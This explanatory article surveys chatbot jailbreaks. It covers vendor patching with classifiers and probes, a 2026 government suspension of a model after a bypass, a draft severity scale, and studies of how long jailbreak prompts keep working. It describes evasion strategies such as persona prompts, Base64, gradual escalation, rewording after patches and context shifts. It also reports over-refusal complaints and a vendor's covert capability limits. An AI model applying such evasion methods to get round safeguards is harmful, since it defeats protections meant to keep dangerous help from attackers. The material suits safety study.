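False positives give people with legitimate work a reason to look for a way round a chatbot's restrictions. During a hantavirus outbreak, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends, which summarises the Journal's account, doesn't suggest that the researchers tried a jailbreak. It also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions, because health workers and drug researchers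 rely on the answers.

Some people jailbreak chatbots to help the vendor. Of the 28 jailbreaks Zhu and colleagues tested, 15 came from outsiders who submitted them to Anthropic's reward programme, and five from expert testers, including those at the British and American governments' AI institutes.

Others intend harm. Terrorist groups have used every major chatbot and jailbroken them where necessary, according to a study cited by The Decoder. Members of online forums have used jailbroken models to make sexual images of real women. But it is often hard to tell from a prompt what its author intends. People familiar with the weapons questions put to Claude, Gemini and Grok could not tell whether the users were trying to build something or testing the chatbots, according to Mediafax's Romanian summary of the Wall Street Journal's report.

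### Testing in good faith

OpenAI's terms forbid testing safeguards without permission, and researchers who do so may look just like attackers to an automated system. Some researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise that a vendor won't ban or sue people who test its product responsibly and report what they find. They argue that outsiders find weaknesses the vendor has missed, and that the threat of a ban discourages careful researchers more than criminals, who can open another account.

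The main objection to a safe harbour is that anyone can claim to be a researcher. If insiders can't tell a test from a real attempt to make a weapon, a vendor that trusts such claims could protect the people it most needs to stop. A safe harbour could reduce this risk by requiring researchers to register first, limit the harmful detail they collect and report promptly. But registration would exclude some people, such as a hobbyist who finds a flaw by accident.

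Reward programmes already give some testers permission, but in return OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict what those testers publish. People who report flaws independently may get no response. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI, three other organisations behind the models they tested, and the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT. By the time they submitted their paper, only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the findings.

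## How vendors close a jailbreak

Before a vendor can close a jailbreak, somebody has to notice it and decide how much it matters. The vendor can then update the safety classifiers around the model in days or weeks. Training the model itself to refuse takes longer and usually comes with a new version, and the old version may stay on sale for a year.

These changes happen on the vendor's servers, so they reach every user at once. An iPhone owner can keep a jailbreak by putting off Apple's next update, but a ChatGPT user's next message goes to whatever model and filters OpenAI is running by then. The vendor also doesn't have to announce the changes. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had placed limits on its new model without telling users, then backed away from them after AI researchers and developers accused it of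 "secret sabotage".

### Reports and triage

Vendors learn about jailbreaks from public posts, their own monitoring and people they invite to attack their systems. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, took only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for Fable 5 that drew malicious answers to single questions. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's testing of safeguards, announced this on X (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes worked while the model carried out several steps of an attack with software tools. Anthropic said at the launch that its own reward programme had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

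A reward programme's payment rules influence what people look for. To test an early set of classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs such programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their pay depended on how many they got (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). A trick that produced only one answer was therefore worth less. In June 2026 Anthropic announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

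Monitoring can catch jailbreaks that nobody reports. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. The company admits that this policy hurts its relations with customers.

Vendors then triage the findings to decide which ones matter. When the jailbreaker Pliny claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic checked the examples in the post and concluded that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available elsewhere, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The answers from another model may have come from Opus 4.8, which takes over when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic also searched recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got past the classifiers to something dangerous.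 The whole review took less than a week. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and outsiders can't repeat its search of users' conversations.

### Teaching a classifier from one example

The quickest technical fix is usually to retrain a safety classifier. The classifier scores how harmful each message looks, and the vendor blocks everything above a chosen threshold. To cover a new jailbreak, the vendor trains the classifier on examples of it labelled harmful and ordinary messages labelled harmless, until its scores match the labels. But a vendor that has just received a report may have only one example, and training on that alone would mostly make the classifier recognise that one text.

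Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, got round this by having a language model write more examples. They gave it one successful jailbreak, told it to summarise the strategy, and had it write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per type of attack. They combined the results with ordinary messages from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and used the combined set to retrain Llama Guard 2, a small Meta model that screens requests before the main model answers.

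The researchers tested this on six types of attack, including ciphers and gradual persuasion over several turns, against GPT-4o and two smaller open models. After the classifier had trained on one example of each type, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on new attacks of the same type. When the researchers altered each type in a way the classifier had not seen, for instance by combining gradual persuasion with a code, the rate fell by 93.6%.

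Without the machine-written examples, 12% of attacks still succeeded on average across the original and altered types, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000 attempts. The researchers also had a language model write text patterns for a filter to search for. These patterns worked well on attacks of the same type but lost more of their effect on altered ones, presumably because they depended on particular wording.

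The retrained classifier blocked only slightly more harmless messages than before. Peng and colleagues suspect this is partly because they trained it on the same kind of messages they used to test it. They also chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker could study the new classifier and design an attack to beat it. They didn't measure how long a vendor would need to do the same on a live product.

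Even a fast patch helps only if the vendor notices the jailbreak early and the first few successes do little damage. Both conditions probably hold when people coax insults out of a chatbot, but they may not when someone needs only one answer about a pathogen.

### Classifiers built from written rules

Anthropic tries to block weapons-related jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on examples generated from a list of plain-language rules, which they call a constitution. The rules set out what to allow, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what to block, such as helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training wrote questions and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translated and reworded these and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules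 and generate new examples without waiting for an attack.

One classifier reads the user's message. Another reads the answer as the model writes it and updates its score at every token, so it can stop the answer midway. Participants in the reward programme spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking a prototype, and nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but only because a mistake in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

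The prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test on chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It raised the refusal rate on the Claude website by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation.

Further testing exposed weaknesses in having two separate classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a harmless text for the model to reassemble, or the model could answer in code words that look innocent to a classifier that checks the answer without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute.

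To bring the cost down, they put a much cheaper check in front of it. A linear probe is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity while it writes. The model has already done the work of understanding the text, so the probe needs roughly 20,000 times fewer operations per token than even a small separate model would. It also averages its score over a run of tokens, so that one alarming word doesn't set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

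final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe can flag more exchanges because a flagged exchange gets a second check from the larger classifier instead of an immediate refusal. In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

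The researchers had people attack four safeguard designs in turn, each protecting a Claude model. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Live requests refused | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
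| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computation. Anthropic says the newest design adds about 1%. The reduction in false positives is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in their own test, and two of the other new designs refused less than the final one.

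The robustness results depend on very few successful jailbreaks. One more high-risk jailbreak would have doubled the newest design's rate and made it worse than the two designs before it. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the design that put a small classifier before a larger one, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. The automated search in Zhu and colleagues' study got past Anthropic's classifiers almost every time.

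### Retraining and replacing the model

Updating a classifier doesn't change the model, which would still comply with a request that got past the filter. Vendors therefore also train the model to refuse. Training is slower than updating a classifier, and riskier because it can affect other behaviour, as it did when Claude v1.3 began refusing harmless role-play.

Vendors can combine this work with other improvements in a new version, which takes months. Anthropic released two replacements for Fable 5 in five months, first Fable 5.1 and then, in November 2026, the version described in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. A new model can make a large difference, as OpenAI's Astra did in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests.

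Vendors retire old models much more slowly, partly because businesses build products on them. Google Cloud, which sells access to Fable 5, says it will retire the model no sooner than 8 June 2027, almost a year after its release. In the meantime, Anthropic can tighten the classifiers around it.

### Fable 5 from 9 June to 1 July 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra classifiers for cybersecurity. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past these classifiers. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

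Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on whether the finding came up by chance. Herrera and Nolan's sources said the call was about something else, but Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

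On Friday 12 June officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a national security threat without further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order from the Commerce Department. The order was an "is-informed" letter, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone that evening.

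Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as few, simple and already known. The company later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. Other cybersecurity experts made a similar argument in an open letter, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

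The government's letter didn't explain the threat, so its concern is known only in outline. Officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Herrera and Nolan. One official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because they fell short of Mythos. That may be why officials were not persuaded when Anthropic pointed out that weaker models could do the same. They may have worried about what else the bypass could get out of a stronger model.

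Officials also objected to Anthropic's response. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter, according to Nolan.

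The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Officials were already uneasy about how widely Anthropic was sharing its Mythos models.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the specific results in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but weaker evidence about the bypass itself. Less capable models can match Fable 5 on easy flaws, but the same prompts might have gotten more from Fable 5 on harder code, where its extra skill would matter. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, though it has published only a summary of its tests.

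Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and the company trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. But Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but still let this technique through.

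On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and to the safeguards around them.

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The company gave no figure for altered versions of the technique, which Peng and colleagues' classifier handled less well. It also didn't say how much of the 19 days was spent on negotiation, so the classifier itself may have taken much less time.

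### The safety margin and its price

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use covers work that professionals do with permission and criminals do without it, such as breaking into a system. Fable 5 also blocks these requests until Anthropic has a better way to tell who is asking. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

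Classifiers make mistakes near any boundary, so Anthropic sets them to block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, though ideally they would allow the benign requests and most of the low-risk ones. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's classifiers block some requests only out of caution, and this margin limits the damage from a jailbreak. The classifiers distinguish sharply between a request for ransomware and a request to fix a bug, and a weak jailbreak can only partly disguise a request. It may get an answer from within the margin but still fall well short of anything dangerous. Anthropic placed the Amazon finding among these weak jailbreaks.

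Stricter safeguards also produce more false positives. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic. The newest weapons classifier would have refused only 0.05% of requests to Sonnet 4.5, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects, including most of biology and chemistry.

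The classifier that ended the ban flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't published how much more often. Users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Some of the additional false flags were probably unavoidable. By Anthropic's account, the bypass amounted to a request to fix code, which programmers make all day, so a classifier that blocks nearly every instance of it is bound to stop some ordinary requests too.

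Google's chatbot drew similar complaints in August 2026, but the evidence is thin. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), an unsigned blog post, collects complaints from Google's forums that an update to the Gemini app had begun blocking harmless fiction and a question about converting a document. It also cites an app-tracking site that shows the app's store rating falling from 4.66 to 3.86 stars. The post gives two different dates for one of its main sources, and forum complaints can't show how often the filters misfire. It also doesn't link the update to a particular jailbreak, so it is weak evidence that Google was closing one.

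### Scoring how severe a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious the Amazon finding was. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

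| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

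The scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level, for instance if there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain score is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

Publishing a jailbreak raises its discoverability score to the maximum, even though the technique hasn't changed. While only the discoverer knows it, an attacker would have to find it independently, which gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. Once it is on Reddit, anyone can copy it, including people who could never have come up with it. A privately reported jailbreak can therefore become more severe overnight if the details leak. This is a safety reason for vendors to ask testers to keep quiet until a fix is ready,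 and to work faster if the details get out.

A jailbreak's score falls when the capability it unlocks becomes public. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software disclosed in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw when nothing else could find it would have scored high for capability gain. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero and drop to CJS-0.

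By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0, since many other models could do the same. Officials who believed the bypass unlocked Mythos-level skills would have scored its capability gain much higher. Using the scale wouldn't have settled that disagreement, but it would have shown both sides what to test, namely whether the technique gets anything out of Fable 5 that other available models can't provide. The draft covers only cybersecurity, and so far the vendor scores jailbreaks of its own product.

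## How long jailbreaks last

How long a jailbreak lasts depends on what is being timed. A prompt can stay online long after the chatbot has begun to refuse it. The exact text can stop working while a lightly reworded version still gets answers, and the underlying idea, such as a character without rules, can keep working after both have failed. A claim that a jailbreak "lasted" eight months therefore means little unless we know whether the text stayed online, the text kept working, or only the idea did.

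### Time online

Shen and colleagues found five prompts that got forbidden answers at least about 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They report that the earliest had been online for over 240 days. This is how long people could find the prompt, and it may have stopped working sooner, because Reddit and prompt websites don't remove posts when OpenAI patches the prompts in them. The success rates came from fixed versions of the models from March 2023, so they don't show whether the prompt still worked on ChatGPT after 240 days online.

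The researchers also timed whole families of similar prompts. Families with fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and larger ones for 208. These figures run from the first recorded prompt in a family to the last, so a family of eleven can span 208 days even if people gave up on each prompt after a few weeks. Larger families also tend to have longer spans because they contain more prompts, and a family with a single prompt has almost no span.

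The 11 largest families spanned 68 to 280 days. Three were still gaining prompts when data collection ended in December 2023, so the average of 208 days is probably too low for these families. The average measures how long people stayed interested in a kind of prompt. People may lose interest because a prompt stops working, but they may also keep sharing one that no longer works.

### How long the exact text works

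Shen and colleagues tested how long jailbreak prompts kept working by running the same set on three versions of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released to developers during 2023. The set included the 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and a random sample of 129 prompts from the smaller ones. The table shows attack success rates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
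|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.410 | 0.685 | 0.998 | 0.644 | 1.000 |
| 13 June | 0.413 | 0.671 | 0.997 | 0.614 | 1.000 |
| 6 November | 0.416 | 0.103 | 0.477 | 0.162 | 0.867 |

The June version made hardly any difference. On the November version, 39 of the 55 prompts (71%) fell below 0.1, including some that had been among the most effective. The average prompt was now much worse than no prompt, since the plain questions still had a success rate of 0.416.

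The researchers then used the prompts that had stopped working to ask for the sum of one plus one, and the November version refused to answer that too. It was evidently reacting to the jailbreak prompt rather than the question, and Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against such prompts.

The dates give a range for how long an exact text worked. A prompt that appeared on 1 March and worked on both earlier versions, but not on the November one, lasted between 104 and 250 days for someone who always used the latest version. The range is wide because the researchers had only three versions to test. ChatGPT's site may also have changed at other times. The "Basic" family, which includes the original DAN prompt, gained its last recorded prompt on 11 October, almost four weeks before the November version. Shen and colleagues think OpenAI's patches may have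 ended its spread, but people could also have switched to newer prompts.

Three prompts from the smaller families, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November. OpenAI may have been less likely to notice prompts that few people shared, which would give jailbreakers some reason to keep theirs secret. Three prompts are too few to establish that, and the researchers didn't test it.

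### When the context changes

The same text can also start or stop working without a patch. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, using seven open-weight models and three automated methods of writing jailbreaks. They wrote each jailbreak against a model in its default state, then sent the identical text to the same model with each of five system prompts that gave it a personality, such as extraverted or conscientious. None of these prompts was meant to affect safety. The researchers turned off the randomness in the models' replies so that chance wouldn't account for the differences.

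None of the harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak, whatever the system prompt. When a jailbreak was used, the system prompt could change the success rate greatly. Giving Llama 2 7B a conscientious personality raised one method's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same personality raised another method's rate by four percentage points and left the third's unchanged, so it didn't simply make the model more obliging. With Llama 3.1 8B, one of the personalities lowered the success rate from a default of 54% to 2%. In a further test, 15 role descriptions that users had shared online produced success rates from 4% to 64%, compared with 14% by default.

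In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and method, at least one of the five personalities gave a higher success rate than the default state. This is close to what chance would produce. If the default state were no different from the personalities, it would have the highest of the six rates only one time in six, so some personality would beat it in about 17 or 18 of the 21 combinations. The size of the changes is stronger evidence that ordinary tests make models look too safe. The default state also had no clear advantage, even though the researchers had written the jailbreaks specifically for it.

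These were small, fairly old models, and the method behind the jump from 2% to 58% relies on the model's word probabilities, which ordinary chatbot pages don't display, so we can't use the figures to estimate how much ChatGPT's behaviour varies. But a vendor can rewrite a consumer chatbot's system prompt at any time, and users can often add standing instructions. Someone who reports on a forum that a prompt has been "patched" may just have used it in a different context from the person who posted it.

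Context has also affected results in tests of commercial models. The security company SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against GPT-5 and gave it a safety score of 13.6% with no safety instructions in the system prompt and 57.1% with basic ones, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Unlike the personalities, those instructions were meant to make the model safer.

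### Variants after a patch

After GPT-3.5's November version stopped most of the prompts, Shen and colleagues reworded them automatically in several ways and tried again. The best prompt's score, which had fallen from 0.998 to 0.477, rose to between 0.517 and 0.857, depending on the rewording method. It usually took fewer than ten rewordings to beat the original text's score.

The average prompt recovered less. Its success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, regaining 29% to 49% of what it had lost. Even the higher figure is slightly below the 0.416 success rate for the same questions with no jailbreak prompt. Rewording restored the best prompts, but most of the others still did worse than no jailbreak prompt. A forum reader who picks a reworded prompt at random would probably do better asking the question directly, though a reader who tests several and keeps the best could do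 well.

A patch that depends on wording is easier to evade than one that recognises the attack's strategy. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier, for instance, still stopped most altered attacks. OpenAI never described its November safeguard, but the partial recovery suggests that the safeguard depended a good deal on wording.

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard described a way to get nude images from ChatGPT and put public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard altered the prompt and again got concerning images, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

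In May Mindgard reported another technique to OpenAI, a slightly changed version of a viral prompt that led ChatGPT to make graphic violent and sexual images. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images*, which draws on the BBC's reporting, Mindgard at first got an automated reply. Its researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but minor changes got round the block. When the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company investigated and added further protections, but the researchers said that more small changes still produced disturbing images.

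OpenAI seems to have blocked the reported wording within weeks, but the same idea kept working after at least two attempts to stop it. Prompts using the idea also had to get past more than one safeguard. According to Malwarebytes, OpenAI's documentation describes classifiers that check the request before ChatGPT makes an image and a model that checks the image before the user sees it.

Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from showing that flaws persist. The reports also don't give the number of attempts each image took. The BBC reviewed examples, so a misunderstanding is unlikely, but a few examples can't show whether OpenAI's changes made the technique work less often.

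That distinction came up again in July, when Mindgard used the technique on Grok. A video showed it still working the weekend before the story appeared, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt itself. Mindgard said repeated attempts could eventually succeed. Both accounts can be accurate, since a prompt that works once in 20 attempts on average would fail five times in a row 77% of the time. Reports that a jailbreak "works" or "has been fixed" often leave out the success rate.

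An old idea can also work against a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a new method of safety training and after about 5,000 hours of testing by people trying to break it. At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media. One of them, the security company Tenable, needed four messages and used a technique similar to Crescendo, which escalates gradually over a conversation. Tenable and another group, NeuralTrust, got instructions for making a petrol bomb. These are not hard to find elsewhere, so the results are weak evidence of how well GPT-5 protected more dangerous information, but they do show that gradual escalation still worked after OpenAI changed its safety training.

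### Older methods on newer models

Huang and colleagues rescored 11 jailbreak methods across many models with their strict judge, which gives a broader picture than individual cases. Success rates generally fell as models got newer, most clearly within the same model family. This is good evidence that developers have made published methods less effective, although developers whose models came out after a method had more time to train against it.

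Smaller models sometimes had low jailbreak success rates too, and seemed safer than larger ones, because they couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave muddled answers. As with Base64 requests, how long a method works depends partly on whether the model can understand it.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, reports a large test of three recent Anthropic models at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. An automated system sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and some months later to Fable 5.1, using different kinds of attack. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. These are the success rates for the attacks that ran in full:

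| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates, including role-play and codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| A single persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Automated search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewording and search combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

Fixed templates, such as DAN-style role-play and requests in Base64, have almost stopped working. Base64 requests succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 in Wei and colleagues' 2023 test. The two studies used different requests and standards, but that probably doesn't explain a fall from 34% to less than 0.2%. An old persona prompt will therefore probably fail on these models, though posts containing it may still be online.

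Attacks that respond to the model's answers succeeded much more often than attacks that don't. Newer models weren't always safer. Fable 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 resisted them worse than either. The largest change was in persuasion, which uses no feedback from the model and succeeded 18 times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5.

Some of this may be due to the test, because Franco's system used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the others, and a better attacker would raise the success rate whatever Anthropic had done. But the automated search's success rate on requests that endanger children fell from 10.17% to 5.49% with Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker alone wouldn't explain. The ranking of the two weaker models depends on the judging rule. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate when at least three judges had to agree, but Opus 4.8 did when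 one or two were enough. Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

Fable 5 also often returned nothing, responding to 56.1% of the attempts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among attempts that got a response, automated search succeeded at fairly similar rates of 10.13% for Opus 4.8, 9.74% for Fable 5 and 12.07% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage under search came from not replying. That matters for comparing the models' training, but a user who gets no answer has still failed to jailbreak the chatbot. The gap in persuasion remained among attempts that got a response, with success rates of 3.07% for Opus 4.8, 0.69% for Fable 5 and 9.50% for Fable 5.1.

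The test left out the system prompts, output filters and monitoring that consumer products use, which would probably lower all these rates. It also used an attacker that doesn't get tired and isn't deterred by the risk of losing its account. The figures are better evidence of which kinds of jailbreak survive than of how often a person would succeed.

Old ideas also last longer with some vendors than with others. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tried the combinations on four leading models. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts against each model, asking about weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one of these areas. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026)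 gives the results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | From expert-guided combinations | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The last figure is a lower limit, because the search ended without finding anything. Another few hundred dollars might not have been enough, and a universal jailbreak may still exist. FAR.AI deliberately used basic techniques and describes resisting them as a minimum standard. Its zeros are consistent with Franco's successes against Fable 5, because a universal jailbreak must work on most requests in a dangerous area, whereas Franco counted every harmful answer across a much wider range of subjects, including insults and misinformation.

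A jailbreak method that OpenAI and Anthropic have largely blocked can still work with little effort on Gemini or Grok. How long a method lasts across the whole market therefore depends on the slowest vendor to block it. This matters for weapons misuse because an attacker can switch chatbots.

### The hours an expert needs

A success rate doesn't measure how much work went into finding the attack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures this work in hours for two leading models released six months apart. Experts needed about ten minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for the older model, using a weakness that was already public. The newer model took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a jailbreak that nobody had used before.

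The report appeared on 18 December 2025 and draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In that time the institute found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a jailbreak like the seven-hour attack.

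The 40-fold increase covers only requests about biological misuse, which vendors guard against more heavily than almost anything else. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the institute, Davies (2025) compares jailbreak times from other tests. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Among recent models from different providers, one might take 30 minutes and another five hours. Davies calls hours a rough measure and says the institute is working on better ones.

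The institute doesn't name the two models or say whether the same company made both. If different companies did, some of the 40-fold increase could reflect differences between the companies rather than the six months between the releases. But the institute's experts were gaining experience throughout, so the hours they needed would tend to understate any improvement in the safeguards.

Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in defences, such as extra classifiers and additional training, rather than to smarter models. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. A new jailbreak therefore won't necessarily take longer to find for a more capable model, which is consistent with Franco's result for Fable 5.1.

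In June 2026, the institute needed a few hours to get past Fable 5's safeguards, which shows that professionals could still defeat the strongest safeguards on sale within a working day. This result doesn't continue the trend from ten minutes to seven hours, because the subject and the standard for success were different.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A browser tool that inserts jailbreak prompts can stop working because the chatbot's page changes or because a patch blocks its prompt. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens to a typical tool, so the numbers here are invented to show how the two risks combine.

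Suppose that page changes break a tool every 60 days on average and that patches stop its prompt every 40 days on average. Suppose also that the two happen independently and at constant rates, so that a failure is equally likely on any day. The daily rates then add:

1/60 + 1/40 = 2/120 + 3/120 = 5/120 = 1/24

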